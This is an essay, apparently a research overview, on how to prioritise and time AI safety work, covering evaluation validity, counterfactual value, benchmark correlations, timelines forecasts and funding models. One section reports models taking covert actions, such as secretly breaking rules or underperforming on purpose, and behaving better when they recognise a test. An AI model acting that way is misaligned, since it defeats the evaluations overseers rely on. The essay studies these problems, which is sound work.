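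DeepMind's team agrees that some researchers should pursue basic science, but thinks too many already prefer it because it is intellectually satisfying. This is hard to verify, since nobody has a good count of how many researchers work on what. The Sonnet result doesn't settle the matter either, because although it is the team's best example, it came from someone who works differently from them. Jack Lindsey, who led that work at Anthropic, finds measurable tasks useful for checking an idea at the end but not especially helpful while he is looking for one. DeepMind's researchers attribute his success partly to unusually good judgement and to new questions that few people had studied, and they may be right.

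DeepMind's team has changed its priorities, but Anthropic has continued more fundamental work toward a more general understanding of language models. In July 2026, it published a paper on a "global workspace" in these models. Neuroscientists use that term for a theory in which the brain makes some information available to many separate processes at once.

### When models recognise a test

All four kinds of test become less reliable if models recognise them and behave differently. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems, and OpenAI examined this in September 2025. They trained models to reason about a set of rules against secret misbehaviour before acting. Across 26 evaluations, OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or doing badly on purpose, in 13 per cent of cases before the training and 0.4 per cent after it.

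The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in a test, which weakens an otherwise excellent result. They misbehaved less when the researchers made them more aware of this, and more when the researchers made them less aware. Apollo and OpenAI therefore couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from recognising tests.

The problem is particularly bad for trends. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test and otherwise behaves as it would in ordinary use. Then

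observed misbehaviour = real misbehaviour × (1 − share of tests recognised)

If three generations of models misbehave 10 per cent of the time except when they recognise a test, and they recognise 20, 60 and 95 per cent of tests respectively, researchers will observe misbehaviour rates of 8, 4 and 0.5 per cent. These results will look like rapid progress even though behaviour outside the tests has not improved. More capable models are also better at recognising tests, so the error is likely to grow as the systems become more dangerous.

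Deliberately flawed models have a similar weakness. A model with a planted goal may hide it during an inspection, so a detection method could fail for reasons researchers don't notice. If the planted flaw is so crude that the model shows it even during an obvious test, detecting it is easier than the task the method will face later. Weak-to-strong experiments are less affected for now, because the students mostly classify answers and have little reason to act differently in a test. A much more capable student might follow its supervisor's intentions during the experiment but not in real use.

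Researchers can try to make tests more realistic, but some models can detect text written by another language model, which rules out the easiest way of producing many tests. Researchers can also suppress a model's internal recognition that it is being tested, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. However, the pattern they subtract may also affect how the model thinks about right and wrong, in which case removing it could cause some of the misbehaviour that then appears. DeepMind's researchers don't believe this happened with Sonnet, but they think it is important to check. Without such a check, a developer can't tell how much of the 8 per cent misbehaviour was there all along, though it would be reckless to go back to trusting the earlier result of zero.

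## Would the work be done anyway, and can it do harm?

A method can pass every test, carry over to later systems and still make little difference, because somebody else would have developed it anyway. The counterfactual value of a piece of work is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. Suppose a foundation pays outside researchers to reduce a chatbot's false statements. Users may benefit a great deal, but the company that sells the chatbot already has staff working on the problem, because it loses customers over invented citations. If the staff would have found the same fix six months later, the counterfactual value of the foundation's funding is that users got a better chatbot six months sooner.

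If we set aside any harm the work does, we can write

counterfactual value = benefit × (1 − P(others would do it in time))

As an invented example, suppose the chatbot work brings 100 units of benefit and the company is 95 per cent likely to do it anyway. Its counterfactual value is then 5 units. A theoretical project with an expected benefit of only 20 units, which others have a 10 per cent chance of doing, has a counterfactual value of 18. A large present payoff can therefore count against a project, because companies have their own reasons to pay for improvements that customers notice.

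### What companies already work on

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) is meant to help funders avoid duplicating such work. It covers 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and includes only technical research on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse. The papers covered nine approaches, and two more approaches had no papers.

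| Approach | Papers | Forecast for companies' effort |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | Stays high |
| Interpretability | 19 | Stays high |
| Robustness | 10 | Stays high |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Stays high |
| Reducing power-seeking | 3 | Some growth |
| Honest AI | 3 | Some growth |
| Safety by design, including agent foundations | 2 | Stays low |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | Some growth |
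| Model organisms | 1 | Stays low |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 | Stays low |
| AI control | 0 | Some growth |

The forecasts are based on whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Human feedback does well on all three. Model organisms do badly, because a company that deliberately builds a deceptive model may alarm the public and encourage new regulation. If an accident follows, the research may also help prove that the company knew of the danger. The problem with research on interacting systems is that it is hard to say whom to blame when several companies' systems cause an accident together.

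This count is from 2024, and parts of it are out of date. DeepMind's 2025 strategy made AI control a second line of defence, which fits the forecast. The attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated, gave companies a much clearer reason to study interacting systems. The count also leaves out unpublished work. Delaney and colleagues suspect that this omission matters most for robustness, because publishing a defence can help attackers.

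Later counts use different definitions, so they can't simply extend the table. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies with six American universities up to March 2025, using 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Only 4 per cent of all the companies' papers on generative AI dealt with high-risk topics such as misinformation, medical use and persuasion. The universities published about 2.3 times as many papers on generative AI as the companies did, but nearly seven times as many on misinformation (53 against 8). A keyword search of titles and abstracts found no papers from either group on addiction to chatbots or on people forming relationships with them, though it could have missed some.

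A large present payoff doesn't guarantee that a company will do the work, because it also matters who benefits. A customer who gets fewer false answers may keep paying, but many victims of misinformation aren't customers, and a company that publishes evidence that its product is addictive invites lawsuits. Some work on present harms may therefore have high counterfactual value.

The newest count, *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), covers researchers everywhere. It used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. Safety research rose from 0.5 per cent of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 72 per cent concerned interpretability, red-teaming or alignment training. Only 28 covered AI control, deception, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological risk, and 19 covered interacting systems. Researchers outside the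 companies don't seem to have filled the gaps, at least at conferences. But much of the research on catastrophic risk appears elsewhere, so the true gaps are probably smaller.

Not all safety research depends on the organisations and funders best known for it. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* examined about 2,300 safety papers and confirmed a link to a safety organisation or funder on its list for only about 600.

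Even where companies are active, they may do too little or do it badly. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a report whose panel credited companies with work on interpretability and on monitoring models' written reasoning, but judged these measures inadequate to keep a sufficiently capable system under human control. The panel included several researchers already very worried about advanced AI, so the verdict isn't surprising. Delaney and colleagues point out that a company has an incentive to design evaluations that its own models will pass. Outside tests can therefore be worth funding even if the company runs many of its own.

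### Safety gains that come with capability

Some safety scores improve without anyone working on safety, because developers train more capable models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to find out which ones. They collected the results of several dozen language models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and combined each model's results into a single capability score. This score is the first principal component, the weighted combination of results on which the models differ most, and it accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation among chat models. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on each safety benchmark and their ranking on capability. Higher scores mean safer results on every safety benchmark, so a correlation of −1 would mean that the more capable a model was, the less safe it scored.

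| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on oversight | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike whatever their age, gender or race | 0.33 |
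| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. A company could therefore train a larger model, report better scores on these benchmarks and advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing, and it needn't be deliberate. The same test can count as a measure of alignment in one paper and of general ability in another. This happened with Chatbot Arena, which Engels and colleagues used to rate the general ability of their overseers and attackers.

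A high correlation with capabilities is mainly evidence about counterfactual value. If truthfulness scores rise whenever models become more capable, a funder who pays for better scores may be buying something that would soon arrive anyway. Truthfulness can still be important, and a method that improves it in a given model can still be useful. For example, the Brier score measures how well a model's stated confidence predicts whether it is right. Across language models, it had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, so it is a poor way to compare how well different models know their limits. It can still show whether a new technique helps one model, because that model's accuracy stays roughly the same.

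The correlations also don't prove that capability causes the gains. Companies that can afford the largest models may also spend the most on safety training. But this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because TruthfulQA scores correlated with capability at 0.70 even among base models, which haven't yet been trained to be chatbots.

A low correlation suggests that capability alone won't improve the score, but the benchmark may still be a bad one. The negative correlations are more useful to a funder, especially the one for sycophancy, because they point to problems that grew as models improved. The figure for weapons knowledge is almost true by definition, since a model that knows more biology knows more dangerous biology. Even so, it shows why a general rise in safety scores shouldn't be treated as a fall in risk.

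All these figures are for models from 2024 and earlier, and such correlations change over time. ANLI, a language test designed to fool the best models of its day, may once have measured something separate from general ability, but by 2024 its correlation with it was 0.82. Ren and colleagues sensibly recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. They also call alignment theory a "counterproductive paradigm" for guiding research, but their data can't show this, because they tested benchmarks and had none for interpretability or for detecting planted misbehaviour, let alone for agent foundations.

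### How better safety could make things worse

Some researchers worry that safety research could be harmful, not just wasteful. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) considered research on how systems cope with situations unlike their training. He assumed that companies hold a system back until it is reliable enough. On that assumption, if research makes the system reliable enough sooner, companies release it sooner, and it is no more reliable at release than it would otherwise have been.

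Christiano objected, in the discussion below the essay, that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed. Suppose both start at zero and rise by 5 points a year, and research then adds 10 points of reliability:

| Release rule | Without the research | With the research |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability reaches 50 | Year 10, reliability 50 | Year 8, reliability 50 |
| Reliability and speed add up to 100 | Year 10, reliability 50 | Year 9, reliability 55 |

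Under Christiano's rule, half of the added reliability survives until release, and the company accepts a slightly slower system in return. More generally, suppose that reliability improves at a rate *a* and speed at a rate *b*, and that the company gives speed a weight *w* relative to reliability. Then

share of added reliability that survives = *wb* / (*a* + *wb*)

Critch answered that reliability matters so much in practice that he could treat it as the only factor, which amounts to setting *w* near zero. Neither of them offered data. Critch's assumption seems plausible for surgical robots and driverless cars, which are hardly usable unless they're reliable. It fits chatbots less well, since companies sold them widely even though they still invented citations. An earlier release also does harm only if people would have used the extra time to prepare. Critch didn't want researchers to avoid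 the subject, and thought it was a good education for anyone concerned about existential risk.

Unreliability keeps AI out of many uses that businesses and armed forces would pay for, including autonomous weapons. Safety work that removes this barrier would make AI more valuable and attract investment, which could bring transformative AI before anyone is ready for it. Competitors or rival governments might then cut corners to keep up. Keeping the safety methods secret wouldn't necessarily help, because rivals would still see the advantage and respond to it without having the methods.

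A partial fix can also do harm if it leads a company to release a dangerous system it would otherwise have held back. Suppose a company will release a system if it estimates the risk of catastrophe at 5 per cent or less, a risk it accepts because most of the harm would fall on other people. At 8 per cent, it waits. If research lowers the risk to 4 per cent, the company releases the system, and the world's risk from it rises from zero to 4 per cent. If the company would have released the system at 8 per cent anyway, the same research halves the risk.

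Whether fixing small failures does harm also depends on how systems fail. If failures grow gradually worse, each fix prevents some harm, and the remaining failures serve as warnings to developers. If systems seem safe until some new ability suddenly makes them dangerous, fixing the small failures may remove the warnings without preventing the large failure. This would be particularly bad if alignment is much harder than developers believe.

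Critch also worried, as he had in his work with Krueger, about releasing many systems that each serve one person faithfully. He preferred to build systems whose workings and fairness other people could check. Christiano expected firms, governments and markets to use aligned AI much as they use people now, and thought the AI could help negotiate agreements. They disagreed less about alignment here than about whether existing institutions could cope.

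Some safety work has already done other harm. Silva cites papers that found that filters for toxic language and some alignment training harmed users from racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English. Those papers presented their findings as ethics research. None of the 2,182 papers that Silva counted as safety research named Black communities. This is partly because Silva's definitions assigned most work on social bias to ethics, but safety researchers can hardly correct these harms if they leave them to another field.

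### The case of human feedback

Training from human feedback is a good test of these arguments because it began as safety research and became part of a very successful product. Delaney and colleagues think its largest benefit to companies is that it makes models more helpful. A model trained only to predict text may continue a question with more questions, while one trained on people's preferences is more likely to answer it. Strauss and colleagues credit applied alignment research with helping to make OpenAI's and Anthropic's products prominent.

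The technique's success may have caused harm. If it made language models easy enough for the public to use, it probably brought money and competitors into AI development sooner. It may also have led people to trust the models more than they should. Ren and colleagues found that the gap between models' confidence and their accuracy was on average 11.5 per cent larger in chat models than in base models. But chat models go through several kinds of training, so human feedback may not be the only cause.

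Companies had strong commercial reasons to make their models follow requests, so somebody would probably have found a way before long. If companies were only months from a similar method, the early researchers deserve little blame for speeding up AI and little credit for making chatbots better behaved. Waiting might also have done harm, because companies would have kept training larger models in the meantime. The eventual jump in usefulness could then have been more sudden, leaving less time to learn from weaker systems.

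Some evidence suggests that people exaggerate the importance of human feedback in both directions. On MT-Bench, some of the best base models did better than many chat models, so much of what people like in an answer seems to come from general capability. But a benchmark doesn't measure how easily an ordinary person can use a product, which may have mattered most to investors. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much human feedback sped up the investment.

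Delaney and colleagues expect companies to focus on the versions that already work and give less attention to speculative ones, such as debate between AI systems. A few more outside researchers today would make little difference to the versions that already work, but they might help the speculative ones a good deal.

### Tools, warnings and rules

People who defend useful safety work against the charge of harm argue that its value extends beyond the product it improves. Tools and skills accumulate, so researchers who have spent years making present systems reliable should be able to respond faster when a more dangerous problem appears. This is plausible, but those tools and skills are also what companies are most likely to pay for themselves, since they need them too.

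Early warnings are a better candidate for outside money. An experiment that shows a model deceiving its developers can persuade people who would ignore a theoretical argument. Companies are reluctant to run such experiments because the results could bring bad publicity and new regulation, which is a reason for others to run them. A warning also helps even if nobody has a solution yet.

Safety research can also change what governments can demand. China's 2023 draft rules required AI-generated content to be "true and accurate". The final version dropped this requirement, probably because lawmakers realised that no current system could comply, according to Delaney and colleagues. If researchers had known how to build a system that could, the requirement might have survived, and companies that didn't care about accuracy would have had to adopt the method too. Such a rule also weakens Critch's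 argument about release dates, because a regulator can raise the required level of reliability as the technology improves.

Demand sometimes comes before the research. European data protection law gave people a right to have their personal data erased, which led researchers to study how to remove information from a trained model. Some now use related methods to remove knowledge about biological weapons. Critch valued the European law mainly as a first step, because it established that governments could limit what technology companies do with data.

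Daniel Filan, another safety researcher, replied to Critch that many demands for accountability are unjust or ineffective. Established companies often shape regulation to be lenient towards them and strict towards newcomers. Filan still thought that letting people beyond a company's board and staff make demands of it would probably reduce existential risk, but he wanted researchers to choose which demands to support. Researchers have an obvious reason to be selective about evaluations, because regulators increasingly require them and the companies would like to write the tests.

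## Is safety work worth more now or closer to transformative AI?

A funder who finds work that nobody else would do still has to decide when to pay for it. The decision is easy for the chatbot team's work, because its users are reading false statements today and would keep reading them during any delay. But work with a future payoff may bring the same benefit whether people do it now or in ten years, as long as they finish before transformative AI arrives.

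### Reasons to wait and reasons to start

In 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, examined how the value of work on existential risk depends on when it is done. His main reason for waiting was what he called nearsightedness, meaning that threats are harder to see clearly the further away they are. A researcher might spend a decade on the safety of self-improving AI and then learn that AI wasn't the greatest danger, that she had chosen the wrong part of the problem, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved it anyway. She might also have worked much faster with tools invented later. Ord thought she had left too much to luck, though he didn't blame her for failing to foresee this.

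Four other effects favour an early start, including course setting and self-improvement. Course setting means checking whether the whole effort is going in the right direction. A community that trains specialists for the wrong risk loses less if it finds out in the second year than in the twentieth. Self-improvement means lasting gains in ability, such as a degree, political influence or a better-run organisation, which people can use for longer if they get them sooner.

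Growth means using work now to get more work later. Ord thought that money in the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades, and that an hour spent early on persuading others to join could produce a hundred hours later. The last effect is serial depth. Some research has to happen in order, like building the floors of a skyscraper, so hiring more people at the end doesn't help much. Ord was least certain about this effect, because the examples he knew from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

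He guessed that specific research done in 2014 could plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. Work that brought in more people, or pointed them in a better direction, could produce ten times as much value. He offered no calculation for either number. The bets described earlier fit the first guess fairly well, since researchers foresaw more problems than they solved. Human feedback is the exception, because a method from 2017 became standard within a few years.

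Ord allowed for some early research, such as finding out whether a risk is credible or getting academics interested in it, but he valued it mainly for its effects on growth and direction. Readers of the version that the Global Priorities Project shared wanted more early research. One argued that doing research, rather than just talking about it, attracts people who want to do research instead of people who like to talk. The same reader pointed out that a movement may break up, or its members may lose interest, before they do the work they postponed.

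After finishing the essay, Ord added another reason for early research, which he credited to Owen Cotton-Barratt. Suppose researchers will have put 1,000 years of work into a risk if it arrives in ten years, and 10,000 if it arrives in thirty. If each doubling of the total brings the same benefit, one extra year of work matters ten times as much in the early case. That extra year helps in both cases if someone does it now, but only in the late case, where it matters less, if someone does it in twenty years.

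Another reader objected that whoever solves the easy problems first leaves only harder ones for everyone else, so the advantage cancels out. This would be right if people knew when the risk would arrive, because only total progress would matter. But Cotton-Barratt's argument depends on the timing being uncertain. If the risk arrives early, the people who planned to work on it later won't get the chance.

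### What a shorter wait changes

Ord's advice assumed a wait of 25 to 35 years before the period when he expected most of the risk. He cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among a group of leading researchers.

Efforts to grow the field lose the most value if transformative AI arrives sooner. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note on planning for different arrival dates, estimates that the effective altruism community, which has funded much of the work on AI risk, has historically grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. The table shows how much a fixed amount of effort would multiply at those rates.

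| Wait | 10% growth a year | 25% growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.2 times | 1.6 times |
| 10 years | 2.6 times | 9.3 times |
| 25 years | 11 times | 265 times |

Ord expected growth to level off, so the last figure is unreliable. But steady growth of 10 per cent over the wait he considered would give roughly his factor of ten. Over two years, even the faster rate gives much less than a doubling.

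Nearsightedness also becomes a weaker reason to delay, because a researcher who expects transformative AI in two years can already study models that probably resemble it, including some that recognise when they are being tested. A line of theory that needs fifteen years of serial work becomes more urgent as the expected wait gets shorter, but also less likely to finish in time. So a shorter wait mainly favours direct research with quick results over recruitment and long chains of theory.

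### How far the forecasts disagree

The size of this shift depends on when people expect transformative AI. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, from March 2026, Ord's own median estimate for its arrival was 2038, with an 80 per cent interval of 3 to 100 years.

Some forecasts now predict transformative AI much sooner. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to. Scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though people still direct the research.

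Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, the group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, moved their forecasts earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now think that in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows AI down by much, an AI company will probably be able to replace all its human researchers with AI and do better than the best human team working without AI.

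Others expect a far longer wait. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares that group's forecasts with those of an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) by how much non-physical work it could do and at what cost.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
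| Daniel Kokotajlo, as Ord reported in March 2026 | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030; 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Ord, March 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
| Ege Erdil, as Ord reported | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel, spring 2026 | AI that beats the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost | Median 2050 |

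The forecasters are predicting different events, which explains some of their disagreement but surely not a twenty-year gap. Lee also discusses the latest *State of AI Report*, an annual review by investor Nathan Benaich, which predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so it isn't clear how anybody will score that prediction.

There is some reason to give the shorter forecasts more weight. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd says he underestimated it too. This is a good test of who understood recent progress, but people who were right about 18 months of AI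 development may still be wrong about when AI will transform the world.

The evidence behind the November forecasts is also hard to check. Anthropic removed a good deal from METR's report before publication. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up, but accepts that removing them makes METR's work harder for others to verify. Lifland and colleagues wrote their post quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors, although they doubt these would change the main conclusion.

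Forecasts can also change much faster than a research project can. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, another member of the AI Futures Project still gave that milestone a 60 per cent chance by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035. The group's most aggressive model at the time gave less than a 4 per cent chance of an acceleration as large as the one the group inferred from METR's report three months later. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. A student who chose a five-year doctorate to suit one of these forecasts and began it in January 2026 would have had to reconsider within a year.

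Ord responds to the disagreement by keeping a wide range of dates in mind. He points out that even people known for short timelines do this, as Kokotajlo's interval shows. He also warns against using uncertainty as an excuse to pick a convenient date, just as a mayor whose town has a 20 per cent chance of a volcanic eruption next year can't plan as though it won't happen.

### Planning for 2027, 2035 or 2045

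Forethought compared three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It compared them by leverage, meaning the expected impact of a given effort if that date is right, and left aside how likely each date is.

People often argue that early arrival offers the most leverage, because few people are working on the problem and AI is more likely to seize power if nobody has had time to prepare. Forethought accepts both points. But a later date gives people more time to raise money, train researchers and understand the problem. The benefit of preventing a takeover also depends on how good the future would be without one, and that may vary with the date too. The note therefore separates two kinds of impact:

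takeover impact = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

trajectory impact = increase in the value of the future without a takeover × chance of avoiding a takeover

Alignment research mostly has the first kind of impact. Work to stop a small group from using AI to stage a coup, or to help societies reason well, mostly has the second.

Forethought estimated the value of the future by multiplying four probabilities, each conditional on avoiding the earlier failures. Mia and Will gave separate estimates, which the table shows in that order.

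| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with power start from good enough values | 57% / 16.0% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| They reflect well and reach good bargains with others | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
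| Resulting value (1 = certain success) | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Both thought the future would be best if AI research became fully automated around 2035. If it happens by 2027, progress may be so fast that a few people gain control before anyone can react. If it happens in 2045, China is more likely to be in the lead, and both considered extreme concentration of power much more likely there than in the United States. Mia's four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14. Correcting this reduces the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 1.93 times to about 1.75 times but doesn't change the order.

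Forethought concludes that the future is worth about 30 to 50 per cent more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case. Reducing takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once could plausibly make a difference if transformative AI arrives soon, but that funders probably couldn't. If AI research is automated by 2027, the main shortage will be of people, and nobody could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars on new projects in the time left. A later date would let funders build up organisations gradually, and perhaps pay for large numbers of AI systems to do research if people can keep those systems under control. For takeover risk, Forethought therefore recommends that researchers focus on AI arriving early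 in a range of two to ten years, and funders on it arriving later in that range.

For people who want to improve the future in other ways, Forethought tentatively recommends planning for 2045. It expects the chance of avoiding a takeover to rise with time, so improvements to the future are more likely to matter. It is unsure whether such improvements would be easier or harder to make by then. People would understand the problems better, but today's safety community might have lost its influence over whoever was building the most powerful AI.

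These estimates are very uncertain. Mia and Will say they could easily have ranked 2027 first if they had made them on another day. Their ratios are similar, but that isn't strong confirmation, because they exchanged arguments and made similar assumptions about China. Their more lasting contribution is the reminder to multiply the reduction in risk by the value of what it protects.

Leverage also has to be weighted by the probability of each case. A researcher who gives the 2027 case a 40 per cent chance and the 2035 case 20 per cent needs to reduce risk by only 0.65 to 0.75 percentage points in the 2027 case to match a reduction of 1 point in the 2035 case. Disagreement about dates can therefore easily outweigh Forethought's difference in value.

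### Short projects, long projects and a mixture

Ord wants the safety community as a whole to support a range of projects, including some that take five or more years to produce results. His example is a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have a real effect. He gave transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time, so the book kept 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have had. He once put off writing another book because he thought the critical moment was too close, and now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

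The same calculation works for other delays:

expected value = value if finished in time × P(transformative AI hasn't arrived by then)

Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years, it will still be the best about half the time after this adjustment, because people's best option is often several times better than their second best. The November forecasts make it harder for a long project to remain the best option. If there is a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI surpasses the top experts before 2028, and that would make the book useless, the book keeps at most 35 to 65 per cent of its value. It would have to be at least 1.5 to 2.9 times as good as a quick project to be worth writing.

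A later arrival would also change which projects are useful. By 2035, different companies might lead the field, export controls might have pushed China into building its own advanced chips, and voters might feel very strongly about AI. Ord therefore advises people who plan for later dates to rely less on the details of today's companies and governments. Forethought's examples of work that pays off late include getting school students interested in the field, supporting junior politicians and building a safety community in China. Detailed plans for using existing techniques are most valuable if AI arrives early.

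*Broad Timelines* recommends that governments and academics do more to prepare for transformative AI arriving early. Ord suspects that people who already work on AI risk focus too much on early arrival, though he admits that he can't see everything they are doing.

Some safety researchers draw a different conclusion from the same uncertainty. They argue that most people should work on short timelines, partly because such work carries over to longer ones better than the reverse. An invented example shows how much this matters:

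| Project | Value if AI arrives early | Value if AI arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| Short, with no carry-over | 10 | 0 |
| Short, with some carry-over | 10 | 5 |
| Long | 0 | 12 |

Without carry-over, the short project is better only if early arrival is more than about 55 per cent likely, but carry-over lowers that threshold to 41 per cent. Forethought partly agrees that work carries over, since researchers who gather around an urgent problem can move on to others if AI takes longer. But the methods they develop may not stay useful as long, as the weakening of chain-of-thought monitoring shows. Some long-term work also can't wait, because nobody can fit fifteen years of building a research community into the last three.

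All of this assumes that short projects have some chance of success. *If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term* considers the case where they have none. Suppose a researcher is convinced that AI will probably cause a catastrophe soon and that no available approach can reduce the risk. A long project will probably be too late, but it is still the better choice because a short project would achieve nothing whether or not the catastrophe comes soon. In the example, the short project's 10 becomes 0. Foundational research and recruitment could then be worthwhile even for someone very pessimistic about the next few years.

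The conclusion follows from the premise, but few people should accept the premise. The essay doesn't endorse it, and a reply points out that people have barely tried most near-term approaches, which is different from trying them and seeing them fail. If transformative AI is likely to arrive early, even a small chance that the short project succeeds can reverse the conclusion. The argument also leaves out the possibility of delaying transformative AI. Lifland and colleagues respond to their own forecast by calling for a pause or a substantial slowdown, which would give both kinds of project more time.

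### How fast to spend the money

Funders can also save their money. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a model of this choice in which a single funder controls all the money for AI safety. Each year the funder spends some of it on research, some on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. A simplified version leaves out influence:

d*M*/d*t* = *rM* − *x*

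d*R*/d*t* = *x*^η

chance of success = ∫ *p*(*t*) / (1 + e^(−*l*(*R*(*t*) − *R*₀))) d*t*

The money *M* grows at a rate *r* and shrinks with spending *x*. Spending adds to the stock of research *R*, with diminishing returns because η is less than 1. AGI arrives at time *t* with probability density *p*(*t*). If the stock of research is *R*₀ at that time, the chance of a good outcome is 50 per cent, and *l* determines how steeply that chance rises with more research. The curve is S-shaped, so extra research helps most when the stock is near *R*₀ and helps little when it is far below or above it.

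The full model has about 40 adjustable values. Cook's guesses included $4 billion of starting money, growth of 20 per cent a year falling to 8.5 per cent, and a 23 per cent increase in research progress for each doubling of research spending. He says he thought about each value for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". The table shows the average share of its money the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

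| How hard it is to make AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | about 25% | about 18% | about 15% |
| Medium | about 30% | about 12% | about 10% |
| Hard | about 35% | about 8% | about 5–6.5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were actually spending at most 3 per cent. If AGI is near, a harder problem favours spending faster, because only a large effort at once has much chance of reaching the steep part of the curve. If AGI is far away, a harder problem favours saving until the funder can afford such an effort.

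With a median arrival of 2030 and a problem of medium difficulty, the best spending schedule improved the model's measure of success by 39 per cent over spending a steady 4 per cent a year. With a median of 2050, the gain was about 12 per cent if the problem was easy or of medium difficulty, but less than 2 per cent if it was hard, where the best rate was already close to 4 per cent.

An earlier model, from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, gave much lower spending rates, with the best rate never above 5 per cent a year even if AGI was expected very soon. The essay describes its model as wrong but possibly useful. In both models, faster spending is better when AGI is closer, and that conclusion is easier to believe than either set of percentages.

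Cook and Corlouer's result also changes with their inputs. A higher discount rate, which covers the chance that some other catastrophe makes the work pointless, favours spending sooner. Slower growth in the funder's money favours spending less, though still more than funders were spending. If clear warning let funders spend 10 per cent of their money in the last six months before AGI, the measure of success would rise by 36 per cent. Commenters on *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* thought the 2 per cent discount rate was much too high. They also found it odd that the heaviest spending came after the most likely year for AGI.

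Cook and Corlouer consider their treatment of research by others the model's biggest weakness. Leaving this research out doesn't matter if others do very little, but if they do a lot, the funder's schedule hardly matters. By Silva's count, safety's share of conference papers has grown more than tenfold since 2020, so this weakness has probably become more serious.

The model also casts doubt on Ord's advice to build influence early. Cook guessed that influence over AI developers loses half its value in under three years, as new companies overtake the ones that listened. He expected research to lose only about 3 per cent of its value a year. If he is right, a funder who expects transformative AI to be a long way off should be careful about buying influence too soon, although skills and a healthy research community may last much longer than a good relationship with one company.

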